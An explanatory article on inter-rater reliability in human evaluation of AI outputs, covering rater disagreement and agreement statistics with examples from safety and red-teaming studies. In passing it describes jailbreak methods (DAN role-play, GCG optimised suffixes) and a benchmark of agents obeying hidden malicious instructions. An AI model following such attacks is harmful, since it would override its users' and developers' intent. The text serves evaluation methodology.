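# Inter-rater reliability in human evaluation of AI outputs

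## What rater agreement is and why AI evaluation relies on it

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which people working independently give the same items the same ratings. In AI evaluation, the items are mostly language model outputs, such as a single chatbot reply or a whole conversation, which raters judge as safe or unsafe, right or wrong, or good or bad. Evaluators ask people whether a reply is harmful because no answer key exists for that question, as it does for a multiple-choice test that a computer can mark. The ratings therefore depend in part on which people they ask.

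In one conversation from DICES, a collection of test conversations with a chatbot, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replies with kind, encouraging words about the wonders of nature, then changes the subject by asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 of these conversations, each labeled by 123 people. Millennial raters as a group considered this redirection unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces the question given to raters of a larger DICES set, which asked whether the last reply seemed unsafe for any reason, including misinformation. That wording allows both judgments, since one rater may think that leaving a falsehood uncorrected helps to spread it, and another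 that steering away from it does no harm.

Suppose an evaluator hires only one rater and reports the share of replies that this person called unsafe. That figure depends on both how the chatbot behaves and how strict the rater is, and one rater's labels can't separate the two. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations and tested whether four chatbots would notice that information was missing or give a confident answer anyway. Two clinicians labelled the same 50 answers without knowing which model had produced which. One found 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%, so the failure rate was 48% or 30% depending on the clinician. With only one clinician, readers would have seen one of these rates and could not have known how much it depended on who did the labelling. The two disagreed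 on 13 answers, and the same clinician was stricter on 11 of them.

Rating more answers would not have fixed this. An ordinary margin of error reflects how many items the evaluator sampled, and it is calculated as if every label were correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, states that adding items does not help if the problem is rater disagreement.

Here, a result is *defensible* if it can withstand a challenge from someone who would have rated differently. A developer can object to the 48% figure by saying that the clinician was harsh. An evaluator with only one rater can't answer that objection, but an evaluator with two can at least show how much the figure changes between raters and which answers cause the change. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) bases all its main results on one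 radiologist's safety labels, but a second radiologist also labelled the same answer options without seeing the first set. The two agreed on 79.4% of options for the label "unsafe" and on only 59.8% for "high-risk". These figures give readers a rough idea of how much the main results depend on the choice of radiologist.

### How a rating exercise runs

The evaluator first chooses the items, which are the outputs that people will judge. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phone apps, the researchers sampled 200 outputs from eight models and made sure that 40 were borderline cases. The mix matters because raters agree more often on easy items. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on 1,040 replies to harmful requests. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 replies. They split on the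 other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human rater had labelled harmful.

The rubric is the written criteria and scale that raters apply. Wan and colleagues wrote theirs after a pilot round and froze it before the main labelling. For requests about weapons or hacking, a reply that supplies steps counts as harmful even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the text has to be plausible enough to do damage. Such choices determine how some replies are labelled. For example, a model asked for fake news might produce a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and add that the story is false. A program that only checks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, but a person judging plausible harm may well not.

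The raters then learn the rubric, often in a calibration session where they score practice items and discuss where their scores differ. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, six raters agreed on the definitions before the main round of rating.

After that they should work alone and blind. The two experts in the phone-agent study saw the instruction, the history, the screenshot, the safety protocol and an anonymised output. They did not see the model's name, any reference label or automated score, or each other's judgements, any of which could lead two raters to the same answer without either having examined the item carefully. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety evaluation of chatbots in adolescent mental-health conversations, ten clinicians recorded their own verdicts before they saw an automated judge's, then stated whether they agreed with it. If they had seen the automated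 verdict first, some of their agreement would have been deference to it.

The last step is to turn the labels into a number. *AURA-Eval* kept 243 items with three labels each. The raters were unanimous on 165, split two to one on 67, and gave three different labels on 11. Reviewers settled the cases that were still unresolved, and the researchers stored those final labels separately from the individual ones. Many evaluations publish only the final labels. If *AURA-Eval* had done that, readers couldn't tell which of the 243 items the raters had disagreed on.

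Red teaming, where people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Wan and colleagues found this measure in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge may be one person, several people, another model or a simple text-matching rule. A table that lists only the success rates doesn't show which kind of judge was used. In Wan and colleagues' own comparison, the human labels came from a single rater, the first author, who counted 22 successful attacks in 520 against one model and 26 in 520 against another, a difference of four labels. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that other raters could have labelled some replies differently, and they treat the labels as one explicit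 reference rather than as the truth.

### Consistent raters, and correct ones

Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one person gives the same item the same rating on different occasions. Researchers usually measure it by hiding repeated items among those to be rated. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two people applied labels that included "annoying", with 80 hidden repeats each. One kept the original label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second rater also drifted, labelling 5.6% of the items from recent papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. People who change their own labels on a sixth to a quarter of the items can hardly agree with each other on all of them, so repeats help an evaluator judge how much of the disagreement between two raters comes from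 each rater's own inconsistency.

Reliability in either form is different from validity, which is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. While labelling, Wan and colleagues noticed that a rater who knows little about a country may accept a fabricated historical claim about it as plausible. If three such raters judge the same claim, all three will probably accept it, and they will agree perfectly on a wrong rating. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject for language researchers, make the same point using the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice.

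The rubric can also be at fault. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Raters could apply that definition almost without error, but the results would not measure safety. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, that a homogeneous group of experts may agree because they share blind spots, and that tight deadlines can push raters toward the same superficial judgement. In Afrasyab's study, all four model judges passed 31 of the 50 answers, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those 31.

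Agreement is still necessary. Artstein and Poesio argue that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the rating scheme does not suit the material. In both cases, the evaluator needs to solve the problem before interpreting the numbers.

### Where human ratings enter AI work

Red teaming is the most obvious place to look for human raters, though they do less of the judging there than one might expect. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 13 used human annotation, while classifiers and model judges were each far more common. Eight of the practitioners who took part in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described some human evaluation or inspection. One had recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether an automatic classifier was accurate enough to trust. Others relied on students or collaborators.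 They had no common standard for choosing raters or designing the protocol.

Human ratings also shape models before anyone evaluates them. To build preference data, developers show raters two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model toward the kind of reply that raters pick. Safety labels on training examples work in a similar way. To estimate how much such labels depend on the labeller, Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label part of BeaverTails, a widely used set of prompts and replies. Any two of the models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. They estimate that if people differ at least as much, a new team of human raters could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the full set. This extrapolation from models to people is rough, but even 3,000 is a lot of training labels to depend on who was hired.

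Experts grade outputs that lay raters cannot assess, such as the clinical answers above. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators graded the same 30 outputs of a drug-research AI system on several qualities.

The drug-discovery team also wanted those grades to check a model judge, which is a language model that rates the outputs of other models. Human ratings matter especially here because a model judge may go on to rate far more outputs than any person will read, and evaluators trust it based on how well it matches a small sample of human ratings. In Afrasyab's study, one model judge passed 84% of the 50 answers, 32 percentage points more than one clinician and 14 more than the other. How lenient the judge seems therefore depends on which clinician it is compared with.

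### Three sources of disagreement

Raters disagree for different reasons, and what an evaluator should do depends on the reason. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish operational failures (slips), policy ambiguity (an unclear rubric) and value pluralism (different standards).

A slip is a mistake by the rater's own standards, or a misunderstanding of the task. Some DICES raters marked conversations unsafe because the *user* had been offensive, although the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), panels of radiologists read the same chest X-rays and disagreed about fractures mainly because some readers missed subtle breaks that others spotted. The remedy for slips is better training and quality control, and raters who see their error will usually admit it.

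Even careful raters interpret an unclear rubric differently. In the drug-discovery study, one annotator marked 1 of 30 outputs "Below Target" for keeping to its scope and another marked 13, mostly because they read the rubric differently. More practice with the same wording might not have helped; someone has to rewrite the criterion or add examples that settle the doubtful cases.

Raters can understand the task and read the rubric the same way but still disagree because they apply different standards. The X-ray readers who disagreed about an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs mostly saw the same thing but applied different thresholds. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts' ratings diverged because they disagreed about what AI should be doing at all. Retraining such raters until they agree would only hide the disagreement. Oesterling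 and colleagues call instead for deliberation about whose view should count and how.

The line between an unclear rubric and different standards is hard to hold, and the flat-Earth reply shows why. Oesterling and colleagues treat deflection as a gap in the policy, since the DICES instructions never settled whether changing the subject is an adequate response. They also treat the generational split over this very conversation as a difference in values. Both descriptions seem right. Whoever closes the gap in the rubric has to decide whether a chatbot owes its user a correction, and that decision takes a side. (They disclaim any causal link between a rater's generation and a rater's values.)

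### A short history

Concern about disagreement between raters long predates chatbots. In medicine, it goes back at least to the 1940s, when doctors began using chest films to diagnose diffuse lung disease and found that different readers interpreted them differently. *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists* lists badly exposed films, competing classification systems and unfamiliarity with the disease's appearance among the early causes.

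Social scientists met the problem in content analysis, where coders sort newspaper articles and other texts into categories so that researchers can count them. The counts are of little use if another coder would have sorted the texts differently. In 1955 William Scott objected to using the plain percentage of matching labels, because coders with only a few categories will often match by chance, and he proposed a coefficient that corrects for this. Jacob Cohen published the better-known kappa in a psychology journal in 1960. Joseph Fleiss extended the approach to more than two raters in 1971, and Klaus Krippendorff's alpha came into use in content analysis during the same decade.

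Language technology researchers were late to measure agreement. For years, dialogue researchers supported their claims with their own interpretations of examples, and readers judged whether these sounded plausible. By the mid-1990s, readers had begun to ask for evidence that other people could make the same judgements. In 1996 Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, showed that colleagues were reporting agreement in at least four ways that could not be compared, and urged them to adopt kappa from content analysis. They did, and according to Artstein and Poesio, kappa quickly became the field's standard. The statistics now used to measure agreement on chatbot ratings mostly come from that decision.

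Carletta also held that in subjective coding of this sort "there are no real experts", and that the proper test is how well complete novices do with the written instructions alone. Evaluators who hire clinicians to grade medical answers evidently disagree, with good reason, since a novice cannot tell whether the medicine is right. But Afrasyab's two clinicians used the same written criterion and still differed by 18 points.

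## Measuring agreement on yes-or-no and category labels

Two raters read the same 100 chatbot responses and label each one safe or unsafe. Both say "safe" on 90 responses and "unsafe" on 2. They disagree on the other 8, with only rater A saying "unsafe" on 4 and only rater B saying it on the remaining 4.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **A: unsafe** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
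| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The raters' agreement is 0.92, 0.91, 0.33 or 0.29, depending on the coefficient, and all four values are arithmetically correct. The coefficients differ mostly because their inventors had different ideas of what raters would do "by chance".

Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of responses, (90 + 2) / 100 = 0.92. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why such figures aren't comparable between studies. The first, which comes from Scott, is that chance agreement is higher when there are fewer categories. Two people who choose evenly at random match on half the items if there are two categories and on a third if there are three. The second is that chance agreement is higher when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of items belong to one category and two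 raters assign labels at random in that proportion, they will match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, like most of the alternatives, corrects for this with one formula. Write A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The top of the fraction is how much agreement above chance the raters achieved, and the bottom is how much was possible. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

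Cohen's kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each rater kept their own label totals but assigned the labels without regard to the responses. Raters A and B each say "safe" 94% of the time, so by chance they would both say "safe" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of responses and both say "unsafe" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. The expected agreement E is the sum, 0.8872, or about 89 matches out of 100, compared with the raters' actual 92. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29.

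Kappa can rank two sets of labels in the opposite order from percent agreement because chance agreement, E, varies so much from one question to another. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, two coders independently catalogued attacks from the research literature. They agreed on the class of attack 78.62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. They agreed on whether evidence for the attack was present 88.78% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.28. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 14% for the class of attack, where the coders had many classes to choose from, and about 84% for the presence of evidence.

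### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Scott's pi uses the same formula but calculates E differently. Scott pooled both raters' labels and assumed that anyone labelling by chance would follow the pooled proportions. In the example, 12 of the 200 labels are "unsafe", again 6%, so pi is also 0.29.

The two coefficients differ when one rater is stricter. Suppose rater A says "unsafe" on all 8 disputed responses, so that A has 10 unsafe labels in total and B has 2. Percent agreement is still 0.92, and pi is unchanged because the pool still has 12 unsafe labels in 200. But Cohen's E falls to 0.884, so kappa rises to 0.31 even though the raters now disagree about how common unsafe responses are.

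Some critics treat this as a defect of kappa. Artstein and Poesio find it less paradoxical than it sounds, because the two coefficients answer different questions. Cohen's E is the chance that these two particular raters match, given their habits, while Scott's is the chance that two arbitrary raters match. An evaluator who has to defend a result against people who would have rated differently is mostly interested in arbitrary raters, which seems a good reason to prefer pi. In practice the choice often matters little. One of the two clinicians in Afrasyab's study was much stricter than the other, and their labels still give a kappa of 0.47 and a pi of 0.45. (Pi can never be higher than kappa, and the two are equal only when both raters have the same totals.)

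Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two raters and requires the same number of labels on every item. An item's agreement is the share of rater *pairs* whose labels match. If c people rate an item and n of them choose a given category, that category contributes n(n − 1) / (c(c − 1)), and the item's agreement is the sum over all categories. With three raters, a unanimous item scores 1, a two-to-one split scores 1/3, and three different labels score 0. The observed agreement A is the average over all items. For the three-rater labels in *AURA-Eval*, A is 0.77, although the raters were unanimous on only 68% of items, so it helps to check which of these two figures a study reports as "agreement".

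To calculate E, Fleiss squared each category's share of all the labels and added the squares. This is Scott's definition of chance agreement, not Cohen's, so with two raters "Fleiss' kappa" equals Scott's pi. The misleading name has caused a lot of confusion. According to Artstein and Poesio, the "kappa" that Carletta persuaded language researchers to adopt was Fleiss's coefficient, and researchers in that field often write "kappa" when they mean pi.

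Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.08. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn without replacement from all 200 (188 "safe" and 12 "unsafe") differ, which is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.1134. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.1134 = 0.294.

Scott in effect put the first label back before drawing the second, which gives 0.1128 and a pi of 0.291. For category labels with none missing, this is the only difference between alpha and Fleiss' kappa, or between alpha and pi when there are two raters. If n is the total number of labels, then

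alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / n

The gap shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows. It could reach 0.05 with 10 responses and 20 labels, but it is under 0.004 with 200 labels.

No such rule connects alpha to Cohen's kappa. When both raters have the same totals, alpha is slightly higher than kappa (0.294 against 0.291 here). When rater A makes all 8 of the extra unsafe calls, alpha is still 0.294 but kappa is 0.310. The two coefficients can therefore differ even for two raters with no missing labels, although James, in an otherwise useful guide to choosing a coefficient, states that they are mathematically equivalent in that case. The statement would be nearly true of alpha and pi.

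Alpha's main practical advantage is that it can handle missing labels. If some raters skipped some responses, the calculation uses the available pairs of labels and leaves out any response with only one label. An evaluator can also count some disagreements as worse than others, for example by treating "safe" against "borderline" as half as serious as "safe" against "unsafe".

### What happens when failures are rare

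On a different set of 100 responses, the raters again disagree on 8, four each way, but this time they agree that 46 are safe and 46 are unsafe. Percent agreement is still 0.92. Each rater uses each label half the time, so E is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

Kappa was 0.29 for the original set. In the balanced set, raters labelling by chance would disagree on 50 responses, far more than the 8 actual disagreements. In the original set, they would disagree on only about 11, because nearly every response is labelled "safe", so 8 disagreements is not much better than chance. Because of this prevalence effect, kappa, pi and alpha are all lower when one category is rare, even if percent agreement is the same.

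Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, calculated how strongly prevalence affects kappa when raters' skill is fixed. He assumed that each rater is equally accurate on both categories and that raters make mistakes independently. Under those assumptions, kappa depends on prevalence but percent agreement doesn't. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time, for example, agree on 90.5% of responses. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half the responses are unsafe, 0.61 if 10% are, 0.45 if 5% are and 0.14 if 1% are.

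Red teams often work at the low end of this range. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, about 4% of the attacks on one model succeeded. At that rate, two raters who are each right 95% of the time have an expected kappa of about 0.41. As a red team makes its model safer, its raters' kappa will therefore tend to fall, even if their accuracy doesn't change.

The effect is easy to find in published data. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) present a system in which language models debate whether a response breaks a safety policy. To test it, they had three people label responses from nine sets, most named after the attack that produced the responses. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") attack tells the model to play a character without restrictions, and GCG adds a computer-optimised string of text to a harmful request. The last column of the table below is calculated from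 the two columns before it, assuming that all three people labelled every response.

| Set | Responses | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa | Share of labels in the rarer category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 100 | 100% | 1.000 | none |
| Adaptive Attacks | 50 | 100% | 1.000 | none |
| PAIR | 100 | 93% | 0.893 | 32% |
| DAN | 100 | 92% | 0.527 | 6% |
| TAP | 100 | 90% | 0.855 | 36% |
| DrAttack | 100 | 87% | 0.826 | about half |
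| AutoDAN | 100 | 83% | 0.773 | about half |
| GCG | 100 | 80% | 0.725 | 41% |
| Puzzler | 100 | 64% | 0.475 | 35% |

The three people were unanimous on 92% of the DAN responses and 80% of the GCG responses, yet kappa is 0.527 for DAN and 0.725 for GCG. Prevalence explains the reversal. The calculated share for GCG fits the automated judges' scores elsewhere in the paper, which imply 40 unsafe responses out of 100. The share for DAN can't be reliably checked this way, because each judge's scores are the same on DAN and AutoDAN, which looks like a copying error. But if the DAN labels had been split about evenly, 92% unanimity would have given a kappa of nearly 0.9, so the published 0.527 only makes sense if one label was rare.

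Puzzler and DAN have similar kappas, and Suleymanov and colleagues describe both as "moderate" agreement, but kappa alone doesn't show how much the two sets differ. On Puzzler, the labels were fairly mixed and the raters disagreed on more than a third of the responses, so they had real trouble deciding what counted as unsafe. On DAN, they disagreed on only 8 of 100 responses.

The two perfect scores come from sets where only one label appeared. Everyone labeled every Alpaca response "safe" and every Adaptive Attacks response "unsafe". When only one label appears, A and E are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero and has no value. The published table nevertheless lists 1.000 for both sets and includes them in its average of 0.786. The average of the other seven sets is 0.725.

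*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five language models as raters. In one subset, all 473 prompts ended up with the same consensus label, and the paper reports a kappa of −0.001, explaining that the labels hardly varied. Another paper reports 1.000 for almost the same situation. Neither number measures whether the raters could recognise the missing category if they saw it.

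### The dispute over the remedy

In 1990, Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein discussed the paradox that raters can have high agreement but a low kappa. Statisticians still disagree about whether kappa is at fault.

Gwet argued that Cohen and Scott overestimated chance agreement because they calculated it as if every label might be a guess. He reasoned that most raters know the answer to most items, and that two raters can match by luck only on an item that at least one of them guesses. His coefficient, AC1, keeps the formula (A − E) / (1 − E) but calculates chance agreement, E, by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that two raters match when at least one is guessing, which is 1/2 for two categories. The second is the probability that at least one is guessing, which nobody can observe, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the raters use the labels. If p is the overall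 share of "unsafe" labels, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels are split evenly and close to 0 when one label is rare.

In the example, p is 0.06, so the estimated probability of guessing is 0.2256. E is half of that, 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91. For q categories, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by q − 1. With two categories, Gwet's E is 1 minus Scott's, so as unsafe responses become rarer, Gwet's chance agreement approaches 0 and Scott's approaches 1. In the balanced set, both chance agreement values are 0.5, and AC1 and kappa are both 0.84.

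An older coefficient, S, also removes the prevalence effect. It defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if raters picked each category with equal probability, so S is 0.84 for both sets. Scott objected that anyone could raise S by adding a category that nobody uses. If the rubric in the example also offered "unclear" and neither rater ever chose it, S would rise to 0.88. AC1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree and would rise from 0.910 to 0.915, while kappa would not change.

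Gwet supported AC1 with simulations in which 95% of items belonged to one category. Each simulated rater either knew the right answer or tossed a fair coin. In some runs both raters had a 5% chance of tossing the coin, and in others one rater's chance was 20%. He defined the true reliability from the items for which both raters knew the answer. Kappa underestimated it by 32% to 60%, while AC1 was never off by more than about 2%.

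That is a good result if raters behave like this, and the dispute is mostly about whether they do. Someone who is paid by the item, has just seen forty harmless responses and isn't sure about the next one probably clicks "safe" rather than tossing a fair coin. Suppose two raters never read the responses and each marks a random 6 out of 100 as unsafe. They will match on about 89% of them, with a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.87. The raters in the worked example, who did read the responses, have an AC1 of 0.91.

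Gwet could reply that such lopsided totals are evidence that raters aren't guessing. That may be reasonable for two doctors diagnosing a rare disease, but it is much less convincing for safety labels, because "safe" is the obvious label to click when nothing stands out. An evaluator who reports only AC1 therefore has little protection against careless raters.

The low kappa is also arguably correct. If 4.2% of attacks really succeed, the earlier rater who is right 95% of the time catches nearly all of the successes but also wrongly flags 5% of the far more numerous failures. The rater therefore reports a success rate of about 8.8%, more than twice the true figure, and more than half of the flagged responses are actually safe. The same rater would produce excellent labels for an even mix of safe and unsafe responses. Because equally skilled labeling is much less useful for finding unsafe responses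 when they are rare, an evaluator should want kappa to fall.

Gwet's own example of the paradox supports the same conclusion. Two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree on 118 (94.4%), and AC1 is 0.94, but pi is −0.03. Gwet writes that values this low "would be difficult to justify". But all 118 agreements are in the common category. The raters used the rare label seven times between them, never for the same person. If the rare label were "unsafe", anyone relying on these raters to find unsafe responses should be alarmed, and only pi is low enough to show the problem.

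A low kappa can result from poor raters, rare failures or both, as DAN and Puzzler show, and you can't tell which from the value alone. Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement separately for each category. For "unsafe", this is twice the number of responses that both raters called unsafe, divided by the total number of unsafe labels, which gives 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) = 0.33. For "safe", it is 180 / 188 = 0.96. When one rater calls a response unsafe, there is a one in three chance that the other does too, which most people find much easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.29.

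Machine learning researchers call this quantity the F1 score, treating one rater's labels as the predictions and the other's as the truth. *CTI2TTP* (2026), a study of how to extract attackers' techniques from security reports, reports an F1 score averaged over all the techniques alongside Cohen's kappa, on the grounds that F1 is more informative when the labels are very unbalanced. The average would be the wrong choice for a red team, because averaging 0.33 and 0.96 gives 0.65, which hides the low score that matters.

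Agreement per category is not corrected for chance, but a correction is easy to add. Raters who assigned "unsafe" at random to 6% of responses would have an agreement of 0.06 on that category. Subtracting 0.06 from the observed 0.33 and dividing by 1 − 0.06 gives 0.29. The same correction for "safe", with 0.94 as the chance level, also gives 0.29. So in this example kappa equals the chance-corrected agreement on unsafe responses, and a value of 0.29 is hardly a paradox if 0.33 is already considered worryingly low.

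For two raters, the table of four counts is the best thing to publish because readers can calculate all of these coefficients from it. If there is only room for a couple of numbers, agreement on "unsafe" and a kappa or alpha is a sensible choice. AC1 can be reported alongside them but shouldn't replace them.

### How uncertain the coefficient is

In the worked example, kappa depends heavily on the 2 responses that both raters called unsafe. If the sample had happened to include 1 or 4 such responses, kappa would have been quite different. A confidence interval shows how much kappa could vary depending on which responses are sampled.

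The simple large-sample formula for the standard error of kappa is the square root of A(1 − A) / n, divided by 1 − E, where n is now the number of responses. Here that is 0.0271 / 0.1128 = 0.24. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa, is about −0.18 to 0.76. This formula treats E as known, although E is also estimated from the sample. A fuller formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, which Gwet reproduces, allows for this and gives about −0.07 to 0.65. On either calculation, these 100 responses are consistent both with agreement no better than chance and with fairly good agreement.

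The balanced set has the same number of responses and the same 8 disagreements, but its interval is 0.73 to 0.95. The evaluator would need more than 1,100 responses to get an interval that narrow when only 6% of the labels are "unsafe". AC1 has a narrow interval even in the original set, roughly 0.85 to 0.97, but that isn't reassuring, because the 12 unsafe labels have so little influence on it.

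Bootstrapping estimates the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. A computer draws 100 responses at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each response keeps its raters' labels. The computer calculates kappa for the new set, repeats the process several thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* reports a kappa of 0.876 for five model judges on 2,488 prompts, with an interval from 0.862 to 0.888 based on 10,000 repetitions.

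In the worked example, about 13% of the redrawn sets would contain neither of the 2 responses that both raters called unsafe, and kappa is zero or slightly negative in all of those sets. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from about −0.05 to a little over 0.6.

Variance formulas are least accurate with small samples and rare categories. In Gwet's simulations with 20 items, the true variance of kappa was almost five times the standard formula's estimate, but with 100 items the two were close. An evaluator who double-labels 20 responses, almost all of them safe, will probably report a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

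These intervals also don't account for the sampling of raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual formulas cover only the sampling of items. The ordinary bootstrap has the same gap, since it redraws responses but keeps the same raters. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, is unusually informative about the effect of raters. Three people labelled 219 items, with a kappa of 0.851 and an interval from 0.801 to 0.896. Across the three possible pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.819 to 0.898. Changing one person in a pair therefore moved kappa by up to 0.08, nearly the width of the interval. Three people are too few to say what a fourth would do, but readers can see that the figure didn't depend on one unusually compatible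 pair.

### Choosing a coefficient

| Rating design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters label everything, and the question is about these two people | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters label everything, and they stand in for raters in general | Scott's pi or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more raters, with the same number of labels on every item | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
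| Some labels missing, or different numbers of labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
| One category is rare | Agreement on the rare category, plus kappa or alpha with an interval; AC1 only as an addition |
| Every label is the same | None; report the counts |
| Ordered or numerical ratings | Weighted kappa, alpha with a suitable distance, or the intraclass correlation |

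## Measuring agreement on severity scales, and how much is enough

Many rubrics have raters score how harmful a response is, for example from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe harm). If one rater gives a response 4 and another gives it 5, both consider it dangerous. If one gives it 1 and the other gives it 5, one would have let through a response that the other considers severely harmful. Ordinary kappa counts these as equal disagreements because it does not account for how far apart the scores are.

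In 1968 Cohen published a weighted version of kappa that penalises each disagreement according to its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two scores, so 4 against 5 has a penalty of 1 and 1 against 5 has a penalty of 4. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of that number, so the same pairs have penalties of 1 and 16. "Chance" means the same as in ordinary kappa.

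The table compares two imaginary sets of 100 responses. In both, each rater uses each of the five scores 20 times.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 40, all by one point | 10, all 1 against 5 |
| Percent agreement | 60% | 90% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Chance alone would give these raters an average penalty of 1.6 with linear weights and 4 with quadratic weights. The second set has 10 disagreements with a quadratic penalty of 16 each, which averages 1.6 per response, so its quadratic kappa is 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.60. Someone who needs to find dangerous responses should worry more about the second set, and only quadratic weights give it a lower kappa than the first.

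The full scale may not matter, though, if the evaluator publishes only the share of responses scored 4 or above. If the one-point disagreements in the first set are spread evenly along the scale, 10 of them are between a 3 and a 4. The raters then disagree about whether 10 responses in each set scored 4 or above, and plain kappa on that yes-or-no question is 0.79 for both sets. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, repeat Krippendorff's advice to test reliability for the "distinctions that matter", and the only one that matters here is whether a response scored 4 or above.

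Krippendorff's alpha can also penalize disagreements according to the distance between scores. Its interval version squares the difference between scores, like quadratic kappa. Its ordinal version measures distance by how many ratings lie between two scores, which can make disagreements between mild scores count more than disagreements between severe ones in safety data. Suppose 200 ratings on a scale from 1 (mildest) to 5 (most severe) consist of 100 ones, 60 twos, 20 threes, 10 fours and 10 fives. The ordinal distance is then 80 between 1 and 2 but only 10 between 4 and 5. After squaring, the first disagreement counts 64 times as much as the second. An evaluator who cares about the top of the scale should probably use the interval version.

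The interval version treats every step on the scale as equally large, but the step from "mild" to "moderate" harm may be smaller than the step from "serious" to "severe". Stanford AIMS Lab considers equal spacing usually defensible for scales with five or more roughly even points. The textbook's alternative is a threshold model, which estimates where each rater draws the line between adjacent scores, such as 3 and 4. The model gives a rater who rarely gives a 5 a high top threshold, so this reluctance no longer distorts the estimated severity of the responses.

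### The intraclass correlation

Researchers who treat scores as numbers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It starts from the idea that each rating is a sum:

rating = overall average + response effect + rater effect + remainder

The response effect is how much more severe this response is than the average one. The rater effect is how much harsher this rater is than the average rater. The remainder is whatever is peculiar to this rater on this response, including slips. If the three effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings, and the ICC is the share that comes from the responses:

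ICC = V(response) / (V(response) + V(rater) + V(remainder))

If the variances are 1.5, 0.1 and 0.4, for example, the ICC is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic weighted kappa is essentially the same quantity, so the 0.90 and 0.60 in the table are also approximate shares of variance.

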